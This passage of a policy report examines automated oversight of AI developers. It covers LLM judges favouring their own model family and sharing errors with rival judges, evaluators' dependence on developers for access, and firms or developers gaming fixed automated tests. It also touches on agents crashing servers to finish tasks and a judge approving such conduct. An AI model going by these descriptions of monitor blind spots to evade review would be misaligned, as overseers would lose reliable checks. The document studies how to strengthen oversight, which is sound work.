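- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked;
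- interviews with staff;
- permission to run language-model classifiers over the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training;
- for the most thorough inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

The investigators at OpenAI lacked the first of these for the main model. The classifiers are the clearest case of automation that depends on access. An evaluator could write one in an afternoon, but it needs access to training data, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets.

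### Systems that outsiders don't see

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. An internal model may have weaker safeguards than a public one and more permissions, such as the ability to change the company's code or start training runs.

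Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined three laws and one bill as they stood in January 2026. Under each, regulators would learn rather little about such systems:

- The EU AI Act and its code of practice require a detailed report when a general-purpose model goes on the market. For a model in internal use, the main document is the company's high-level safety framework, although serious incidents must still be reported.
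- California's SB 53 requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the evaluation data behind them.
- New York's RAISE Act has a similar rule. It also makes developers register, but they don't have to list their internal systems.
- A proposed federal act would let regulators demand code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask.

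Automated reading is of little use on a quarterly summary. The savings come from searching thousands of transcripts, and under these rules regulators don't routinely receive any. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem, in which regulators need information to direct their oversight but can get it only through oversight.

METR has gained more access through agreements with developers than most regulators can get by law. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR could publish the final report without the companies' approval, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot without public notice.

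METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It rarely contested redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment. Each omission may have been reasonable, but together they probably made the report gentler than one by a body that didn't need the companies to give it access again, and better software wouldn't have changed this.

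### Judges that favour their own family

When an evaluator uses a developer's model to judge transcripts from another model in the same family, the judge may be too lenient. This is hard to measure, because if the judge gives the related model's answers higher scores, those answers may actually be better.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two explanations. Four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts. Every family judged every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements, and no model judged its own answers.

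The gap between a judge's support for its own model family and its support for the others is a poor measure of favouritism, because it mostly reflects the quality of the answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% support and the other families 46% on average. That 16-point gap looks like bias, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families'. The Yi judge looks fair because it gave all families about 50%, even though Yi's answers were the weakest.

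Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. If P(j, c) is the average support that judge j gives to family c, the favouritism of family f is

P(f, f) − the average of P(j, f) over the other three judges

The other judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4%, which was 7.6 points lower than the Qwen judge's score. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the other judges gave them 42.1%, also a gap of 7.6 points. Across all four families, the gap averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. It didn't shrink when the researchers used blind human ratings to control for quality.

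Familiarity seems to explain much of this favouritism. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, token for token, and the estimated favouritism fell by 61% after the researchers controlled for predictability. If so, hiding the name of the model that wrote a transcript won't help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the names removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers.

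These families are older than the models evaluators use now, and picking the better of two chat answers is a different task from spotting misconduct. *Who Judges Matters* also found a larger problem, which is that swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55% of cases. Scoring against fixed criteria is closer to what a scanner does. On that task, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges gave too much credit to models from their own family. GPT-5 did this the most, on a coding test, while two Llama judges were too harsh on medical answers from their own family. Evaluators therefore have to test each judge on the task they plan to use it for.

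A bias of this size is tolerable for deciding what to read first. If it cut a scanner's catch rate from 90% to 83%, the scanner would miss 17 of 100 cases instead of 10. Like any favouritism, the bias matters more when an evaluator compares models.

Family bias may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews of the agents in the Hugging Face case were sympathetic. But without a review of the same transcripts by another company's model, nobody can tell whether Sol's reviews would have been as sympathetic for any agent.

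### Mistakes that models share

Using a rival developer's model as the judge should reduce favouritism, but it helps less with mistakes both models make. If both treat crashing a server as an acceptable way to finish a task, the model under review will do it and the judge will approve it.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges go wrong on the same cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time on a standard test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the judges always fail together. At an error rate of about 8% each, this means that when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time.

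The researchers convert this into a number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

These three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, since 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) is about 1.4. An evaluator that gets the same verdict from three companies' models therefore has much less confirmation than three independent judges would provide.

The true figure may be somewhat better, because an error in the test's answer key would make three good judges all appear to fail on the same case. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key made little difference to a group of weaker judges. But strong judges make so few mistakes that a faulty key could account for a larger share of their apparent failures. However, other evidence also suggests that judges share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites research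 on more than 350 language models in which choosing different providers didn't guarantee independent errors.

These findings concern mistakes shared by two judges, not by a judge and the agent it reviews. Models that misjudge the same answers seem likely to excuse the same conduct too, but these studies didn't test that.

### Rival, open-weight and public models

The correlation between frontier judges and the small open-weight judges in the same study was only 0.07, which favours an open-weight model as the second reader, but the open-weight judges also make many more mistakes. The table gives a rough calculation from the study's averages, for 1,000 judgements of which a frontier judge gets 80 wrong.

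| Second judge | Cases where the two disagree | Of these, the first judge was wrong | Errors that both make |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival developer's frontier model, 92% accurate | 64 | 32 | 48 |
| A small open-weight model, 66% accurate | 348 | 44 | 36 |

If people check every disagreement, they find 12 more errors with the open-weight model than with the rival's model, but they have to make 284 more checks. The rival's model is the better choice for a body short of staff. Both choices miss some errors, so people still have to read some of the cases on which the judges agree.

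The gap between 92% and 66% exaggerates how far open-weight models trail, because the ones in this study were small and old, with at most about nine billion parameters. The gap also depends on the task. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where no group did well, a vote among five of the small models was correct 69% of the time, compared with 68% for the three frontier models. The frontier models' advantage is probably larger on long transcripts than on short answers.

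An evaluator can also keep the same version of an open-weight model for as long as it likes, which makes this year's results comparable with last year's. No supplier can switch the model off. However, the evaluator needs its own computers and people to run them.

Public bodies have built some of the software for automated reading, but tools such as Inspect and Scout still have to call a model that somebody else trained. A body with CAISI's budget couldn't train a frontier model, but it could adapt an open-weight one using its own labelled transcripts. That would give it control over the tool, though the adapted model might still share errors with other models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two models of a different kind, built to make decisions. LLM judges also made nearly all of the errors that one of these models made confidently.

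### When the supplier can say no

A developer that supplies the reading model can end free credits, lower the processing limit, retire the model or suspend the account, even without intending to retaliate. Evaluators ask models about hacking and weapons, which can break the usage rules that developers enforce against criminals. Brundage and colleagues report that researchers fear suspension or legal action for good-faith safety tests. They want "safe harbours" that protect such researchers from both, and note that developers could promise this in their contracts without waiting for a law.

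An evaluator that loses access to the model it uses to read transcripts can usually switch to a rival's model, validate its scanners again and continue, perhaps some weeks late. It can't replace the model under review or that model's transcripts. A developer that supplies both the reading tool and the evidence therefore has more power over the evaluator through the evidence. An evaluator that paid for all its tokens would still depend on the developer for that evidence, so it would have the same reasons as METR to be tactful.

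### Why secret material stays inside

Sending a developer's transcripts to a rival's model is the obvious way to address family bias, but the developer has good reasons to refuse. Raw reasoning and training records could help the rival copy the developer's methods. Some of the material may include personal data, or dangerous technical details that export controls keep from foreign nationals. An evaluator's systems can also leak. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, although it believes they got no sensitive information.

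Brundage and colleagues describe arrangements from other fields that let outsiders examine confidential information without taking it away. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on monitored devices issued by the company. In mergers, a "clean team" reads both firms' confidential records in an isolated "clean room" and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

On-site work protects the developer, but it tends to leave the auditor using the developer's own model, the one most likely to share the faults of the system under review. It also makes it harder for the auditor to keep its tests secret. Anyone who can read an instruction such as "find every case where the agent deceived a person" learns what the auditor suspects, and a developer that saw the tests could train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view,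 keep or train on evaluation material without the auditor's consent.

An auditor could avoid much of this by bringing an open-weight model to the developer's site and running it on isolated machines. This is probably the best use for open-weight models, even if they are worse at reading the material, because the realistic alternative there may be a model from the same family as the one under review.

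Secure enclaves would go further by letting an auditor test a model without seeing it or showing the developer the tests. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from whoever runs the machine. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. The method would have to become much more efficient to handle a frontier model.

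### What it costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and a level 3 or 4 audit several million dollars a year. The model credits for the Hugging Face investigation, about $400,000, would have paid for a level 1 audit at the lower end of that price range.

If CAISI spent its entire $10 million on audits, it could buy 17 to 33 a year at level 1, or at most ten at level 2. Continuous level 3 oversight of four developers, at an assumed $3 million each, would cost $12 million, which is more than CAISI has. The British institute has about eight times as much money and could pay for that oversight with most of its budget left.

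Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make each procedure cheaper, but they also think auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving.

Cost is still a weak excuse for relying on gifts from developers. A government that wanted an independent inquiry into a serious incident could find $400,000 fairly easily. Accounting rules offer a rough test of when such support becomes a problem. They typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. For a body with an annual budget of $10 million, three $400,000 gifts from the same developer in one year would come to 12%.

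### Overseers elsewhere also depend on industry

Overseers in other industries also depend on the companies they examine. Bank supervisors work from the banks' own returns and often rely on outside vendors for software, and some are embedded at the largest American banks. Drug companies run the trials that America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work inside power plants and use the plants' monitoring data.

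An evaluation can still have value when the evaluator uses a developer's records or works in its offices. These regulators show that an overseer can depend on a company's data and still reach conclusions the company dislikes.

But their access rests on law. A drug company must submit its trial plans and results to the FDA before and during testing, and a nuclear plant can't make its inspector leave. METR has run a similar embedded exercise at Anthropic to test how well the company monitors its own agents, but a member of Anthropic's staff initiated it. The EU AI Office has legal powers, so it is closer to the older regulators.

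The comparison with banks and reactors also fails for the reading tool. A bank doesn't make the software its regulator uses to judge whether its loans are sound, and a faulty pressure gauge doesn't tend to make the reactor look safe. An LLM judge may share training methods, reasoning patterns and blind spots with the model it reviews. An evaluator can still test the judge on cases where people have established the right answer, much as an engineer checks a gauge, and if it passes, it matters less who made it.

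Premise 5 therefore holds reasonably well when an evaluator uses a developer's model to choose what people read, as long as the evaluator tests the model on its own labelled cases and reads some of what the model did not select. The premise is much weaker when the evaluator wants to report that a developer's systems are safe, because the developer then supplies the model, the evidence and often the tool that found no problems. Outside the EU, the developer can usually withdraw access to all three.

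## Proposals to spread automation among oversight bodies, and the objections

A regulator with legal powers can examine a developer without its consent. The more ambitious proposals for automated oversight therefore concern what the law should require and how regulators should use their existing powers.

### Rules that wait for automation

People who want AI regulation soon worry that it will come too late to prevent harm, while their opponents worry that early rules will burden small firms and slow useful work. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger" to address both concerns. This is a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until AI can do most of the work of complying with it.

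Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports certain model weights without authorisation. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Testing for this currently takes human experts, whom a small developer may not be able to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated test exists which:

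- identifies the models the law covers, with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% each;
- is available to every affected firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- produces a summary that a person can easily review.

The numbers are placeholders, but with a 1% limit on misses, it could be hard to establish that the trigger has been met. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, the department would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a miss. It is unlikely to have that many, and confirming that each one is dangerous would take the slow human testing that the law is meant to replace. The Secretary would have to decide on weaker evidence, and a Secretary who disliked the law could delay it for years. CAISI, which is part of the same department, would be the obvious adviser, but it has a small budget and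 depends on developers for access.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous capability may arrive before the compliance tool, making the rule too late. They expect the trigger itself to help, because whoever builds the tool would have a market for it. That gives independent software firms a good incentive, but the developers best able to build the tool are also the ones the law would bind, and they stay free of it until someone builds it. O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest subsidised computing and advance purchase commitments, which would help outsiders build the tool. A legislature could also set a date on which the rule takes effect even if the tool doesn't exist, so that nobody gains much by stalling.

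O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a company's AI asking the regulator's AI for guidance and getting an answer almost instantly. No official would read the company's secrets unless a dispute arose. If only the companies automate, every question still waits for an official. An office that can answer 50 questions a week and receives 500 adds 450 to its backlog each week, and the companies with the most persistent software crowd out the rest.

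In British finance, companies may already be ahead of their regulators in using AI. 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had deployed AI agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Firms that use AI may have been more willing to answer, and most of the agents supported decisions that people made and carried out.

### Supervisors with agents of their own

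The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommended that the FCA build an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents would do much of the routine work of supervision. At present, firms assemble and submit evidence, and supervisors read it and ask questions. Under the proposed model, agents would sort the submissions, test the evidence against what the FCA expects, draft requests for more information and keep logs of unresolved issues.

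Mills describes five roles for people as AI takes on more of a task: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, while an observer lets it act within set limits and watches the results. He would let the FCA's AI go no further than the approver level. An agent could draft a demand for a bank's records, for instance, but a supervisor would have to approve it before it went out.

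The better argument for this model of oversight is that it can detect harm no single firm can see. Suppose 200 lenders use the same AI model, and each normally gets 20 complaints a month about rejected loans. An update to the model adds two complaints at each lender. Complaints at one lender vary randomly by four or five a month, so nobody there would notice. Across all 200, complaints rise from 4,000 to 4,400, and the total varies randomly by only about 63. A regulator that pools the data can detect the problem within a month, whereas more frequent inspections of individual lenders might never find it.

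The FCA has since said it intends to become an "agentic regulator". Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, announced this in her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), which National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) summarises. The plans include a "market first responder" agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions, and tools to oversee the 60,000 firms that join the FCA's money-laundering remit in 2028. The FCA is also considering agents that help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, would leave the difficult judgements to human specialists.

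These proposals are mostly plans, and the volume of data will make them hard to carry out. The FCA receives about a billion rows of market data a day. If an agent wrongly flagged one row in a million, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, so it would have to combine related rows and rank them before showing them to a person.

Reed and colleagues, who studied British and EU regulation of online platforms, personal data, finance and AI, think that supervisors will need such systems. Their argument has three steps:

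1. An autonomous agent may act differently next time and can't reliably explain what it did, so a review after the event reveals little about future risk.
2. Supervisors therefore need to observe the system while it runs, with access to its logs and perhaps the authority to suspend it.
3. People can't do this for many systems at once, so the supervisor has to automate.

The argument is plausible for agents that act alone, but few of the agents in the British survey seem to work that way. Reed and colleagues don't test a supervisory agent either. They also doubt that regulators can get the necessary expertise, and suggest that the law could require the big AI providers to analyse system-wide risks instead. That would avoid the skills shortage but make the analysis less independent, since the companies would be assessing the dangers of their own products. Microsoft funded the research, although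 Reed and colleagues also want to regulate AI suppliers, which Microsoft has no obvious reason to welcome.

A more serious worry about agentic supervision is that a faulty tool used by an authority can harm thousands of people before anyone corrects it. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the authority's methods of recovering their debts did lasting damage. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued in its defence that no person had decided to discriminate and that the model was poorly understood. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence.

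Mills's limit at the approver level would help if the approver looked into each case, but an official with a long list of high scores could easily have approved the Dutch decisions one by one. Supervisors also need to check the pattern of a tool's decisions, for example by comparing how often it flags different groups, because unfair treatment may not be visible in any single file.

### Shared tools and common data

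Small bodies could avoid much of the expense of automation by sharing tools. The European Central Bank already shares applications with national supervisors, and AISI offers free testing software. Sharing could also reduce duplicated work. For example, the CMA has built a Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool that scans public tenders for signs of a cartel, and India's audit institution has software that looks for similar patterns.

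A shared technical unit could save testing time as well as programming time. Suppose ten small evaluators want the same scanner, and validating it takes 400 labelled transcripts at ten minutes each. Validating it separately would take them about 670 hours in total. If one unit did the full validation and each evaluator checked 50 transcripts of its own, the total would be about 150 hours. A shared unit might also bring some of the benefits that seem to go with a dedicated suptech unit, though the evidence for those benefits comes from units inside a single authority.

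If ten oversight bodies use the same scanner, they will all miss the same things. Mills worries that shared models could lead many financial firms to make the same mistake at once, and the concern applies equally to their overseers. A company that obtained the shared scanner could also learn to evade detection by every body that uses it. Oversight bodies can limit both problems by sharing the software that runs tests and stores transcripts, while writing some of their own questions and keeping their test cases secret. AISI's Inspect already allows this, because the framework is public but each user supplies the tasks.

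Tools also need usable data. Mills wants firms to provide timely, structured data on outcomes, and wants the FCA to move from periodic returns towards continuous reports prompted by events. Language models have weakened the case for fixed formats because they can read a scan or a slide deck, but they can't make two firms' figures comparable. If one lender counts every angry phone call as a complaint and another counts only letters, a model can extract both numbers correctly and the total will still be meaningless. The regulator has to define a complaint first, and asking for the number in a fixed format is then a fairly small extra step.

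Small firms would find this harder, so Mills suggests simpler interfaces and longer transition periods for them. He leaves open whether the FCA's agents need machine-readable data to communicate with firms' agents, or whether the FCA should allow such exchanges case by case.

Reed and colleagues argue that firms have an incentive not to monitor their AI closely, because monitoring creates evidence against them and a firm that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. If monitoring for the FCA reveals that a lending model is biased, the same record may also prove a breach of data protection law and the EU AI Act. Continuous reporting would strengthen this incentive. Regulators can offset it by being more lenient with firms that report their own problems, as Britain's Information Commissioner's Office promises to do, but one regulator's leniency doesn't bind the others.

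### Testing whether people still understand

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a kind of oversight in which people must do the central part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues worry that researchers will approve work they don't understand, and that flaws in it will end up in trained models, where they are expensive to fix.

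A comprehension audit resembles a thesis defence. It would go roughly like this:

1. Auditors with long-term access to a developer choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models. They study it without telling the people responsible.
2. They call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the researchers explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material but not to answer.
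3. The auditors grade the group's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person has to understand each important part, but nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge.
4. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the researchers fix the gap. Repeated failures cost the responsible unit its authority to release anything.

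The auditors can use AI to prepare, but they have to conduct the meeting and justify the grade from their own understanding.

If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance falls to about 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The method can therefore detect a general loss of understanding with a fairly small number of audits, but it could easily miss one badly understood project.

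Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining human attention in open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per line fell by 64% on code with detectable AI use and by 54% on other code. However, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, comments per line would have fallen by about 65%. So reviewers may be working as hard as ever but have too much to read. Open-source projects also differ from AI companies, where practices may be better or worse.

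Researchers could cram for the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unexpected follow-up questions to expose cramming, and they want no one punished for a poor answer, which reduces the incentive to cheat. Even cramming does some good, because someone who studies the code for two days before an audit ends up understanding it. The bigger problems are that nobody has tried the method on real projects and that it needs auditors who are as expert as the researchers, have no financial reason to please the company and are willing to stop a release.

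Critics could also argue that AI reviewers will soon find flaws better than people do, which would make human understanding an unnecessary expense. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown AI review to be safe enough on its own. That is a good reason to keep the human check for now, though it weakens as the evidence for AI review improves.

Oversight bodies could use the same method on themselves. Each month, a manager could pick a few machine-drafted findings and ask the official who signed each one to explain the evidence without the tool. This would take little time and would show whether officials understand the findings they sign.

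### Companies that satisfy the tool

An automated check is more predictable than a human inspector. Inspectors vary in what they notice, so a company preparing for a visit has to get most things right. If a tool always looks for the same signs, the company can fix those and leave the rest.

The risk is greatest when the company can run the tool itself, as O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger requires. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of passing the approved test, and its developer keeps making small changes and trying again. If the attempts were independent, 100 of them would give it a 63% chance of passing at least once and would cost $1 million in fees. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, so the true chance could be much lower. A developer could also get a dangerous model through without intending to cheat, by fixing the problems the test detected until it passed.

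O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that firms using approved tools properly could face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied. They would deny these benefits to any firm that misled the tool or knowingly manipulated it. Yet fewer inspections would make manipulation harder to discover, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a developer who adjusted a model 100 times was knowingly manipulating the tool. It would be safer to record every attempt and have the regulator run a different, secret test on the final version.

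Companies gamed fixed tests long before language models existed. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. Researchers helped to expose this by measuring exhaust on the road. Companies can also game paperwork, in a milder way. Reed and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act because a regulator can verify that a company did its testing and documentation without judging whether that work made anything safer. If an LLM judge graded the documents, companies would have reason to tailor them to score well, perhaps by padding them, since some LLM judges give longer text higher scores.

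The study of Brazil's central bank, the best evidence from a supervisor that has automated, is more encouraging. Banks there corrected their risk reports and also tightened their lending, which they didn't need to do just to satisfy the software. They could still be gaming parts of the system that the study didn't measure, or start gaming it as they learn what the tool looks for.

Automation can also make some evasion harder. A company that hides a bad payment among a million others has a good chance of getting it past an auditor who samples 100 of them, but is much less likely to get it past software that checks them all. This advantage lasts only if people keep looking for what the software misses.

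Random inspections help because no company can avoid them by scoring well on the tool. Suppose a bank regulator chose 80 banks at random from those its software ranked as safe. If examiners found no severe violations, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of the banks ranked safe had any. That is a loose limit for 80 examinations, but without them the regulator would have no independent check on the ranking.

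### Savings taken as staff cuts

Automation expands oversight only if the oversight body keeps enough of the staff time it saves. If software does 60% of the work, a finance ministry may want to cut 60% of the staff. But if checking the software's work takes a quarter of the time staff once spent doing it, each case still needs 55% of the original staff time. With only 40% of its staff left, the body would handle fewer cases than before.

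| Staff cut | Cases handled, compared with before automation |
|---|---|
| None | 182% |
| 25% | 136% |
| 45% | 100% |
| 60% | 73% |

Even the 45% cut assumes that the tool works from the first day and that the remaining people have the right skills. If the government makes the cut first and the tool works poorly, the body may have lost the people who could have noticed. Rehiring experienced examiners takes much longer than dismissing them.

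Oversight bodies that are automating mostly describe aims other than cutting staff. According to National Law Review, the FCA wants to free its supervisors for more complex work, and supervising the 60,000 firms that come under it in 2028 would use up much of any saving. Britain's Serious Fraud Office plans to use more AI to analyse intelligence and is also getting an extra £8.3 million for proactive intelligence work. The National Audit Office's changes to recruitment could mean fewer recruits or different ones. Mills tells the FCA to prepare for "workforce transition", a phrase that can cover both retraining and job losses.

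Statements of intent are weak evidence, because an organisation that needs its staff to cooperate has a strong reason to promise that their jobs are safe. Its funders may also disagree later. Regulated firms pay for the FCA through fees, so they would have a reason to ask for the savings back. As a clearer safeguard, a body could publish each year how many cases it examined in depth and how many staff hours it spent checking its tools. Parliament or the public could then see whether oversight had grown.

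An agency that already examines everything it should, as the FDIC may do with healthy banks, could reasonably cut some staff when automation saves labour. The bodies that examine frontier AI have few people to cut, so governments are more likely to cite automation as a reason not to hire. If software brought the same saving at the EU AI Office, its 40 safety staff could cover about 22 models a year by the lowest estimate of the labour an audit takes, but only two by the highest.
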